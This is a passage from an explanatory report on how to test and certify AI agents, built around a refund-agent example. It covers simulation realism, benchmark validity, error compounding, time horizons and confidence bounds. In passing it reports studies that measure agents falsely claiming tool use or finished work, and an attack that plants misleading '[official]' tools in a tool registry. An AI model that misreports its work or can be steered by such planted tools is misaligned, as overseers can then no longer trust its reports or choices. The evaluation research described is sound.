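The shop could try the same classification on its own test. If a language model can tell the test requests from last month's real ones, the reasons it gives will show what to change. For example, every invented customer might be called Jane Doe, or none of them might make spelling mistakes.

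### Why agents with tools are harder to simulate

A chat reply depends mostly on the conversation so far, which OpenAI has on record. An agent's next step also depends on files, databases and websites that may have since changed, and a single run can involve hundreds of tool calls. Giving an unreleased agent access to the live systems would solve this problem but could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

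The refund agent shows this difficulty on a small scale. Suppose the old version approved a request at once, and the new version first asks for a photograph. The records contain no photograph and no reply from the customer, so these have to come from another source.

OpenAI let a second language model play the part of the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 records of its own employees working with the coding agent Codex, and gave the simulating model four aids:

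- the record of the original run, so that an identical call could get an identical answer
- a copy of the code as it had been at the time, in which it could run commands
- a collection of earlier tool calls and the responses to them
- access to network services that allowed reading but no changes.

Another model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same run and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, very close to the 50% expected from guessing.

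This is an impressive gain in realism, though a person or a stronger model might still notice differences. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own earlier work in this environment, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones. The researchers also predicted rates for GPT-5.5, but they do not report how those predictions compared with its later behaviour. So for agents, there is more evidence so far that the simulation is realistic than that the forecasts are accurate.

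Simulated users can also make measured error rates inaccurate. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes a study that compared simulated customers with real ones on τ-bench's shopping tasks. The agents' success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Testing with simulated customers overestimated the agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. The simulated customers were also politer than real customers and asked more questions. The mismatch between simulated and real customers was larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English, for whom the agents also did worse.

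Caban suggests estimating how much validity a test retains by multiplying the shares kept at each stage. If task selection keeps 70% of the valid signal, simulation 80% and scoring 75%, at most 42% is left. This is a rule of thumb, and Caban warns that the true figure may be lower when the models used at different stages come from the same provider and share biases. However, Williams and colleagues point out that errors from the simulation and errors from the choice of conversations can partly cancel.

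### Predictions from public conversations

Most evaluators cannot access a provider's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The public version picked the better of two models 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

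*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same approach to five models. For each kind of misbehaviour, it ranks the models by their rate on WildChat and by their rate in real use. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57. Predictions of individual rates were much less exact, with 95% falling within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

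Errors in the six categories of behaviour connected with agents, such as false claims about tools or finished work, were about 37 times as large as in the others. Two thirds of the WildChat conversations contain at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only says hello, so an agent would have little to do in them. An outside evaluator can therefore use public data to learn about ordinary chat, but should not rely on it for an agent that handles refunds.

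Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from four companies and compared the ranking with results from Petri, an Anthropic test that uses invented scenarios. The rank correlation was 0.97 for the 11 models in both. The agreement between two such different methods is encouraging, but both may reflect the models' general quality more than their conduct when the stakes are high. The comparison also involves no real outcomes.

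### Benchmark scores as predictors

A company that chooses an agent by its benchmark score is using the score as a proxy for decision quality. Mondal and Bhardwaj argue that this often goes wrong, on the basis of 28 cases from education, medicine, programming and law. They identify three causes:

- The score measures something easier than what matters. Code generators with high scores on programming benchmarks still introduced security flaws in almost 40% of the solutions they produced.
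- The test is too short. Students finish an exercise faster with an AI assistant, but nobody checks what they can do without it a month later.
- The average hides a group that does badly.

The cases, which come from several fields, show that each of these problems occurs. They cannot show how often, because Mondal and Bhardwaj chose them to illustrate the argument of a position paper and had little reason to include benchmarks that predicted real use well.

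In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmarks agree with each other. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models similarly. Benchmarks of knowledge or reasoning mostly ranked models similarly, but they agreed just as well with benchmarks of other abilities. Safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often agreed weakly, and for bias and refusals the correlation was frequently close to zero or negative.

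In a joint analysis, a shared scoring format had about twice as much influence as a shared subject on how similarly two benchmarks ranked models. BBQ, a well-known test of bias, includes questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other tests of bias.

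Desai and colleagues did not compare any benchmark with real use, but their results limit how well the benchmarks can predict real outcomes. If two safety benchmarks are uncorrelated, they cannot both have a correlation above 0.71 with the same outcome, so at least one must be a mediocre predictor of any given kind of harm. Each might still predict a different kind, since "bias" can mean several things. A shop should therefore read a safety benchmark's questions before using its results to draw conclusions about refunds.

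### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

In programming, researchers can compare a benchmark result directly with a real decision. SWE-bench Verified counts a change to a program as correct if it passes automatic tests. In a real project, a maintainer reads the change and decides whether to merge it into the program.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 written by people, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The projects had merged all 47 human-written changes years before, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them, which shows that maintainer acceptance is a noisy outcome.

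METR adjusted for noise in the maintainers' decisions by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The benchmark score was on average 24 percentage points above the adjusted acceptance rate and 35 points above the unadjusted one, so noise accounted for almost a third of the unadjusted gap.

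Some rejected changes only violated the project's style rules, but others broke another part of the program or did not solve the problem. Valid code can also fail the tests because, as OpenAI points out, they were written to check one particular change. METR checked for this by showing maintainers changes that had failed the tests, and found it in only 1 of 27 tasks.

METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large projects. The model passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff read 15 of the resulting changes and found that none could be merged as it was. The four that had passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work, while the original programmers had taken 1.3 hours on average for the whole task. The later study is stronger evidence, because this one reviewed so few passing changes and METR's staff are not the projects'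 maintainers.

Both studies may make agents look less useful than they are. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas programmers usually correct a rejected change and resubmit it. The newest model in the 2026 study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and its successors may do better. METR does not conclude that benchmarks are useless, or that the models could not learn to meet the maintainers' standards.

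The gap also depends on which outcome matters. Passing the tests may predict a company's satisfaction quite well if it only needs code that works today, but the maintainers' verdict is the better guide if it has to maintain the code for ten years. Similarly, the shop might find that 94% of the refund agent's decisions are correct but many of the accompanying letters give the customer the wrong reason. A test that records only "approve" or "refuse" would not predict complaints about those letters.

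## From errors per decision to failures per task

The refund agent gets 6% of its decisions wrong, but many of the jobs that companies give to agents take a long series of decisions, and a single error can spoil the result. Suppose a café returns a delivery of 20 items and the agent has to decide on each one. If the errors are independent, so that an error on one item makes an error on the next neither more nor less likely, the chance of a delivery without any error is

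0.94^20 = 0.29

At the other extreme, all the errors fall in the same deliveries, so the agent gets 6% of deliveries completely wrong and makes no errors in the other 94%.

### Independent and shared errors

The 20 items have the same delivery date, so the deadline error affects all of them or none. Conflicting evidence may concern a single item, or one courier's report may cast doubt on the whole delivery. In every row of this table, the agent gets 6% of its decisions wrong:

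| How the errors fall | Deliveries without an error |
|---|---|
| All errors are independent | 29% |
| Deadline errors affect whole deliveries, the others are independent | 43% |
| All items in a delivery are of one kind, and the agent decides each conflicting item afresh | 90% |
| All items are of one kind, and the agent settles conflicting evidence once for the whole delivery | 94% |

The error rate per decision therefore doesn't determine the failure rate per task. The shop can measure the failure rate by testing whole deliveries and counting those with an error. It needs a calculation when deliveries are too long or expensive to test often, or when it wants to know how reliable each decision has to be.

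For 99% of deliveries to be free of error, the agent can get at most 1 − 0.99^(1/20) = 0.05% of decisions wrong if errors are independent, about 1/120 of the current rate. If all errors fell in the same deliveries, an error rate of 1% per decision would be low enough. The shop can set a safe limit without knowing how the errors depend on each other, because the chance of at least one error is never higher than the sum of the individual chances. For twenty decisions at 0.05% each, that sum is 1%. At the current 6%, it is 120%, which is too high to be a useful bound.

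Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, use this rule to combine three layers of safety checks. They also give an exact alternative, the chain rule of probability, which multiplies the chance that the first step is right by the chance that the second is right given that the first was, and so on. This holds for any kind of dependence between steps, but each factor has to come from runs in which all the earlier steps were right. According to Bensalem and colleagues, estimating these probabilities from records that are not independent is an open problem.

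Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the first formula around to ask how long a task can be. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, the agent gets through ln(s) / ln(p) steps without an error with probability s:

| Correct decisions | Steps at a 50% chance of no error | Steps at a 99% chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 11 | Fewer than 1 |
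| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |

When an agent is already good, a small gain in accuracy per step makes much longer tasks possible. To have even a 50% chance of completing a million steps without an error, an agent needs an error rate of about 1 in 1.4 million per step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reduces errors per step by splitting a task into the smallest possible steps, so that the model handles only one at a time.

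### Recovery from errors

Agents sometimes notice an error and repair it. While deciding on the twelfth item, the refund agent might see that it misread the delivery date and go back over the first eleven. The original decisions still count as judgement errors, but the task can succeed if the shop hasn't yet sent the customer a final answer.

A simple model shows how much repairs matter. Suppose that the agent spoils a sound delivery with a probability of 6% at each decision. Once it has spoiled one, it repairs everything with a fixed probability at each later decision:

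| Chance of repair at each later decision | Deliveries that are correct at the end |
|---|---|
| 0% | 29% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 30% | 83% |

An agent that repairs its errors can do better on long tasks than one that makes fewer errors but never corrects them. The advantage disappears when an error takes effect at once, for example when the agent sends a payment that the shop can't recover.

### Restarting the agent partway through

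Recorded runs show which errors occur together, but not why. If the agent makes five errors in one delivery and none in the next, the first error may have led to the others, or the first delivery may simply have been harder. To find out, the shop can restart the agent from the middle of recorded runs:

1. Take runs in which the agent made an error early on, and restore the records, the conversation and the agent's notes as they were after the tenth decision.
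2. Make a second copy of each saved state and correct the error there, along with everything that followed from it.
3. Let the agent make the remaining ten decisions several times from both copies.
4. Compare the error rates on those decisions, and count how often the agent repairs the original error.

Suppose the shop does this with 50 deliveries and four runs from each copy, which gives 200 runs and 2,000 later decisions per version. The agent gets 6% of the later decisions wrong after a corrected start and 15% after a faulty one. The items are the same in both versions, so the extra 9 points come from the earlier error. The agent also repairs the original error in 130 of the 200 faulty-start runs (65%). If the chance of repair is the same at each of the 10 later decisions in a run, that chance is 1 − 0.35^(1/10), or about 10%. As with other repeated runs, the uncertainty depends mainly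 on the number of deliveries, not the number of runs.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, recommends a related experiment in which the agent repeatedly attempts the first part of a task, then longer and longer parts of it, while researchers plant errors along the way. This would separate the effects of the task's difficulty, the agent's own mistakes, and its ability to recover.

Planted errors are easier to produce than real ones but may look unnatural to the agent. Sinha and colleagues had a version of this problem, because the false answers they inserted did not match the written reasoning before them. Using errors the agent actually made avoids most of this problem, though the corrected copy still contains text the agent did not write.

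### Error rates in longer tasks

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate per step stays constant. They gave language models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so failures come from mistakes in carrying out the steps. The researchers scored each turn against the model's own previous total, so one wrong sum did not make all later turns count as errors.

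All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the error rate per turn rose as the task went on. The best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the 15th turn without an error. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance of an error-free run would have stayed above 50% until turn 69.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers in the conversation with answers containing a chosen share of errors. Even after a fully correct history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will follow mistakes with more mistakes. Very large models were nearly perfect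 after a correct history but still got worse after a faulty one.

Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing the earlier turns from the conversation helped the other models, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem. Most current agents use reasoning models, so self-conditioning may matter less for them than for the models in the main experiment. But it also appeared in agents working on simulated household tasks, online shopping and GAIA's research questions, and the sums in the main experiment are much simpler than a refund decision.

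In another test, models received many words at once and had to add up the numbers assigned to them. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the error rate were constant, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may manage more.

Evidence from more realistic tasks also points to a decline. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agents' failures, cites a study of web agents that succeeded on 40 to 50% of short tasks. When the same tasks came inside a longer history, success fell below 10%, although the model still had the necessary information. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes one possible cause of such a decline. Software that shortens an agent's history to save space may drop a safety rule because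 the rule hasn't come up for a while. The refund agent could lose the rule about missing parcels this way and then make the same error on every later claim.

*The Horizon Gap* treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption rather than an established law. It concludes that long runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) builds sets of tasks with steadily more steps in several fields, and finds that differences between the fields make a common breaking point hard to identify. The shop therefore can't apply a rate of decline from programming tasks to refunds. It should test deliveries of, say, 5, 10 and 20 items and compare the error rates at the same position in each.

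### Time horizons

METR's time horizon summarises the relation between length and success in one number. Length here means human working time, not the number of steps or the time the agent takes. According to METR (2026), the fitted curve is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the success rate to 80% gives

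80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

| β | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 40% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 10% |

In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's figures in March 2026 were 12 hours at 50% and about one hour at 80%.

The gap exists partly because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. Its success rate reaches 80% only at shorter lengths, where there are few tasks it never solves. A company that always gives its agent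 the same kind of two-hour task may therefore see a success rate close to 100% or close to 0%, rather than 50%.

Another part of the gap arises because models occasionally fail very easy tasks. The curve can fit these failures only by becoming flatter, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR tested this by treating Opus 4.6 as if it had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 to 9 hours, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. METR also suspects that errors in the human times make the 80% figures too low. METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

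Neither figure is very informative about work that requires 99% reliability. METR (2026) explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Extending the fitted curve to 99% is unreliable, because other curves fit the data about as well and give very different 99% horizons.

### Does the risk change during a task?

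Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. The 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth. This model roughly fitted METR's early data, which Ord took as a sign that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

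Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the risk to change over time. Its shape parameter is 1 if the risk is constant and below 1 if the risk falls. Hamilton found values of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. Because of this result, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Ord also pointed out that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's curve.

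Zhao shows that the conclusion about falling risk doesn't follow, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose the agent gets 1% of decisions wrong in half of all deliveries and 11% in the other half. Its overall error rate on the first decision is 6%. Most of the deliveries that reach 20 decisions without an error are easy ones, so the error rate on their next decision is 2%. The risk seems to have fallen by two thirds, although it hasn't changed in any delivery.

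Repeated runs can help separate these explanations. If each task has a constant risk per minute, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind, but it is more likely if the risk rises during a task. Likewise, under constant risk, the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time would be four times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites a study by Merlet Echavarría that found it was only about 2.4 times shorter, which fits a rising risk better than a falling one.

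Zhao's analysis of METR's data found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. Based on pairs of runs from different batches, all five leading models in METR's older data set showed signs of a rising risk, as did three of the five models with enough such pairs in the newer data set. When Zhao used all pairs but only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten leading models showed signs of a rising risk. The case against a falling risk is therefore stronger than the case for a rising one.

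Even a clear result would have two possible explanations. Errors may build up within a task, as Sinha and colleagues observed, or human time may be a poor measure of how hard longer tasks are for agents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives evidence for the second. In METR's data, tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI models than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rises steadily with human time outside that range. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

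### Harm that takes several errors

Some harms occur only if the agent makes several errors. Suppose a fraudster can steal from the shop only if the agent accepts a false identity, then changes the bank details and then approves a refund. If the agent makes each of these errors 5% of the time and they are independent, all three occur in 0.05³ = 0.0125% of cases, or 1 in 8,000. If a single cause produces all three, such as a forged letter that the agent believes throughout, they occur together in 5% of cases, which is 400 times as often.

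The fraudster can also keep trying. An attempt here means one try at any of the three steps, and the calculation assumes that errors are independent. If every refusal sends the fraudster back to the first step, the probability of passing all three steps within 100 attempts is about 1%. If the shop's system saves the steps already passed, the fraudster needs only three errors anywhere in the 100 attempts, and the probability is 88%.

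*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what this means for safety tests. For k steps, each with a small probability p of success, the risk over B attempts is roughly B × p^k if a failure erases all progress, and (B × p)^k / k! if it erases none. The risk grows much faster with B when progress is kept.

They apply this to a published test of a dangerous task with four stages. The testers ran two Gemini models ten times each from a prepared state at the start of every stage, and both models failed every time. Failure is the safe result here, so each model has 40 trials with no unsafe result.

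Such a record doesn't prove that success is impossible. If a model had an 8.8% chance of success at every stage, it would still fail all 40 trials 2.5% of the time. At 97.5% confidence, one therefore has to allow for chances of that size. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how many attempts the model could make before its chance of completing all four stages might exceed 1%:

- If every failure sends it back to the first stage, it needs four successes in a row, which have a probability of 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. The record then supports a claim about up to 169 attempts (185 with a more exact, computer-assisted calculation).
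- If it keeps its progress, any four successes are enough. The record then supports a claim about only 10 attempts.

Both claims assume that, whatever has happened before, the model is never more likely to succeed at a stage in real use than it was from the prepared state. The test doesn't check this assumption, which fails if the model learns from earlier attempts, if one hidden cause helps it at several stages, or if the prepared state lacks something useful that the model would have collected on the way. The claims also assume that there is no other route to the goal. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier research in which estimates from separate stages were lower than the success rate in complete runs.

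The shop can make the assumption more plausible by starting its trials from states saved in real runs rather than invented ones. It also has some control over how much work a fraudster must redo after a failed attempt. If every refusal closes the request and cancels the identity check, the fraudster has to start again from the beginning.

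## Certifying that an error rate is below a limit

Suppose an insurer will cover the refund agent only if it almost never approves a large refund that the shop's policy forbids. An agent that makes such errors can still pass a test by luck, so a clean test record is not enough. A certificate is a statement that the error rate is below a given limit, with a confidence level that accounts for luck. It applies to one agent configuration, one population of decisions and one scoring rule.

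*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators draw test cases independently from a stated population, count how often the system behaves as it should, and use that count to calculate a confidence interval for the true rate. Lumos itself is a programming language for defining such populations, so that anyone can check what a certificate covers. Using it, the researchers found with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 (4B) has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under prompts designed to extract it. A lower bound like this is enough to reject a system, but approving one requires the upper confidence bound, which is the highest error rate still compatible with the test results.

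At 95% confidence, an agent whose error rate is at or above the limit passes the test at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that an agent that passed has a 95% chance of having an error rate below the limit. Suppose a company tests 100 agents, of which 5 never err and 95 have an error rate exactly at the limit. The 5 agents that never err all pass, but about 5 of the others also pass by luck, so about half of the certificates are wrong.

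### How many error-free tests a limit requires

If the agent errs with probability e on each decision, the chance of n correct decisions in a row is (1 − e)^n. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of e that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − e)^n = 0.05

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The last column of the table uses the earlier prices of $10 to prepare a request and $0.50 to run it:

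| Limit | Tests needed with no error | Tests needed with one error | Cost with no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | $3,100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | $31,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,400 | $315,000 |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 | about 474,000 | $3.1 million |

Certifying a limit at lower confidence takes fewer tests. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates systems trained by trial and error, gives a figure of about 45 error-free runs to certify a 5% limit at 90% confidence. Certifying the same limit at 95% confidence takes 59 error-free runs.

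A few runs without a failure are weak evidence that an agent's error rate is low. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which considers when an agent may start to act without a person's approval, points out that a failure rate of 25.9% is still possible after ten such runs.

A good agent can also fail the test. These are the chances of passing the two tests for a 1% limit:

| True error rate | No error in 299 tests | At most one error in 473 tests |
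|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |

An agent with half the permitted error rate will therefore usually fail, and the shop should expect to certify only a limit several times higher than the agent's true rate. The shop also has to choose between the two tests before it starts. If it tests 299 requests and adds 174 more when it sees one error, an agent with a 1% error rate has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

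### Repeated runs of the same requests

Suppose the shop draws 400 requests at random and finds no severe error, which here means approving a refund of more than $500 that the policy forbids. The upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/400), or 0.75%. The shop then runs each request five times, again without a severe error. If these were 2,000 independent tests, the bound would fall to 0.15%.

Repeated runs of one request are not independent tests. If an agent always makes a severe error on one kind of request, and that kind makes up 0.5% of the total, a random sample of 400 requests has a 13% chance of containing none of that kind. Rerunning those same 400 requests doesn't change that. With 2,000 different requests, the chance of missing that kind would be about 1 in 20,000.

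The shop can still use the repeated runs if it counts a request as failed when any of its five runs contains a severe error. With no failed request among 400, fewer than 0.75% of requests fail, at 95% confidence. The error rate in a single run can't be higher than that share, so the 0.75% limit applies to it too. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, treat dependence between test runs differently. Their model includes a separate probability that one failure follows another, and the assessor states in advance how likely such dependence is.

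### Bounds for tests with errors

A method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 gives an exact bound for any number of errors. The bound is the error rate at which the chance of seeing that many errors or fewer would be 5%. With no errors, this is the formula above. If the agent makes 24 judgement errors of any severity in 400 randomly drawn requests, the observed rate is 6% and the upper bound is 8.3%, so the shop could certify a limit of 9% but not 8%.

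*CORE-RL* reports that the number of tests grows rapidly as the observed rate approaches the limit. If exactly 6% of the tested decisions are wrong, the shop needs roughly this many tests:

| Limit to certify | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 170 |
| 8% | 530 |
| 7% | 1,800 |
| 6.5% | 6,700 |

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound, which adds a fixed margin to the observed rate:

upper bound = observed rate + √(3 / (2n))

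| | Clopper-Pearson | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| Bound after 0 errors in 400 tests | 0.75% | 6.1% |
| Bound after 24 errors in 400 tests | 8.3% | 12.1% |
| Error-free tests needed for a 1% limit | 299 | about 15,000 |

Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin whether the agent errs half the time or never, although results that are almost always correct vary much less. Its advantage is that it works for any score between 0 and 1, such as 0.7 for a partly correct letter to a customer, while the Clopper-Pearson method only works for results that are either right or wrong. When counting judgement errors, each result is either right or wrong, so there is no reason to accept Hoeffding's wider margin.

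*Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Hoeffding's inequality to certify which of several actions works best after an agent has failed partway through a task. When the best action succeeded 40 percentage points more often than the next, 128 runs of each action were enough to certify it in 97.9% of cases. When the gap was 6 points, even 512 runs of each were enough in fewer than 0.1% of cases. This is partly because Hoeffding's inequality gives a wide margin of error, but small differences take hundreds of runs to certify with any method.

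### Published certification schemes

Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, tested how well agents choose between tools in a registry that anyone can add to. Each trial starts with a randomly drawn user request. A language model adds five misleading tools to the registry, for example with "[official]" in their descriptions, and replaces them in each of ten rounds based on the agent's last choice. The agent succeeds only if it chooses a suitable tool every time. For two of the five kinds of interference, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the agent's success rate, calculated from 1,000 trials, was about 20%.

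This guarantee is an average over the user requests and the misleading tools that the language model produces. It is an upper bound on how often the agent is right, so it can show that an agent is unfit for a registry like this but not that one is good enough. A buyer needs a lower bound, which the same kind of trials could provide. The 20% refers to ten rounds together. If the rounds were independent, an agent that chose correctly 85% of the time in each round would choose correctly in all ten about 20% of the time.

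*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate for regulators. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. A statistical test called RoMA then makes many small random changes to an input and records the system's confidence in its leading wrong answer each time. It fits a normal distribution to these values and calculates how often the confidence would exceed a set threshold. An extended version, gRoMA, averages the results over randomly drawn inputs and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

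The proposal sensibly separates the political question of how much risk is acceptable from the technical question of how much risk there is. But its guarantee is narrower than "failure probability" suggests, because it is an average over small random changes to inputs that the system already classifies correctly. gRoMA leaves out all other inputs, so it would exclude the refund agent's deadline errors. The result also depends on how well the normal distribution describes rare, extreme values. Levy and Perl acknowledge that it does not always fit, for example when language models are given text with typing errors.

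Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, uses repeated answers. Conformal methods rely on the fact that, if old and new cases come from the same population, a new case is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of them all. The procedure has three steps:

1. Ask the system each of n questions several times.
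2. Have a person check whether the most frequent answer to each question is correct.
3. Divide the number of correct ones by n + 1. The result is the reliability level.

If the most frequent decision is correct for 47 of 50 refund requests, the reliability level is 47/51, or 92%. The guarantee holds on average over new requests and over all the samples of 50 that the shop might have drawn. On that average, the reliability level is below the true share of correct decisions by at most 1/(n + 1), where n is the sample size. For 50 requests, that is about 2 percentage points.

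For any one sample, the reliability level is little more than an ordinary estimate. The refund agent's most frequent decision is correct for 94% of requests, yet 42% of samples of 50 would give a reliability level above 94%. An insurer should prefer a Clopper-Pearson bound, which puts accuracy at no less than 85% from the same 47 correct decisions. That figure is lower, but it comes with 95% confidence for the sample the shop has.

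Mouzouni's method can also return a set of answers that probably contains a correct one. For a request with conflicting evidence, the set might be "approve or refuse", which is certain to contain the right answer and leaves the decision to staff. The method doesn't help with the deadline errors, because the agent refuses every time, so "approve" is never among its answers. Mouzouni says such unsolvable cases are why the sets can contain a correct answer less often than promised. The experiments used single questions, such as school mathematics, rather than long tasks with tools.

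### The limits of testing for rare failures

In 1993, two papers argued that testing alone cannot show that software fails as rarely as the most dangerous uses require. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers an aircraft computer that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that limit, waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years with one computer and 114 years with 10,000 of them.

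Engineers sometimes try to shorten the wait by recording how quickly the failure rate falls as they remove bugs and extrapolating the trend. Butler and Finelli applied this method to six real programs. Finding the last bug that had to be removed to reach the target rate would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that make few decisions in use but can make them quickly in a test. Testing a system that handles one input a day would take 1.3 years if each input took a tenth of a second to test. The refund agent is closer to this exception than to an aircraft computer, because the shop can run thousands of test requests at once. But Butler and Finelli add that someone must also check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Certifying a limit of one severe error in a million decisions would take three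 million error-free tests. If preparing each request and its answer cost $10, the total would be $30 million.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe. Someone who starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for a time t₀ without failure should expect it to run for a further time t without failure with probability

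t₀ / (t₀ + t)

An agent that has made 10,000 decisions without a severe error has only a 50% chance of making the next 10,000 without one, and a 9% chance of making the next 100,000 without one.

Littlewood and Strigini also examined other kinds of evidence. By the same reasoning, a developer whose last ten projects all met their targets has an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding again, which is far too low for an aircraft. Building several versions of a program and comparing their answers helps less than it would if the versions failed independently. Even if separate teams write the versions, one version's failure on an input suggests that the input is difficult, so the others are more likely to fail on it too.

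Later authors often credited Littlewood and Strigini with the claim that no one can prove a failure probability below a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the two reject this reading and say that what a company can establish depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. They accept that fast computers have made very large simulated tests possible, but the main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and the answers are checked correctly.

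### Ways to certify with fewer tests

One reply to the 1993 argument is to use what people know before the test. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a prior, meaning beliefs about how likely each possible error rate is, and updates it with the test results. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when a test produces few or no failures, the conclusions depend heavily on the details of the prior. Conservative Bayesian inference, explained in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), reduces this danger. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method uses the least favourable prior that fits them.

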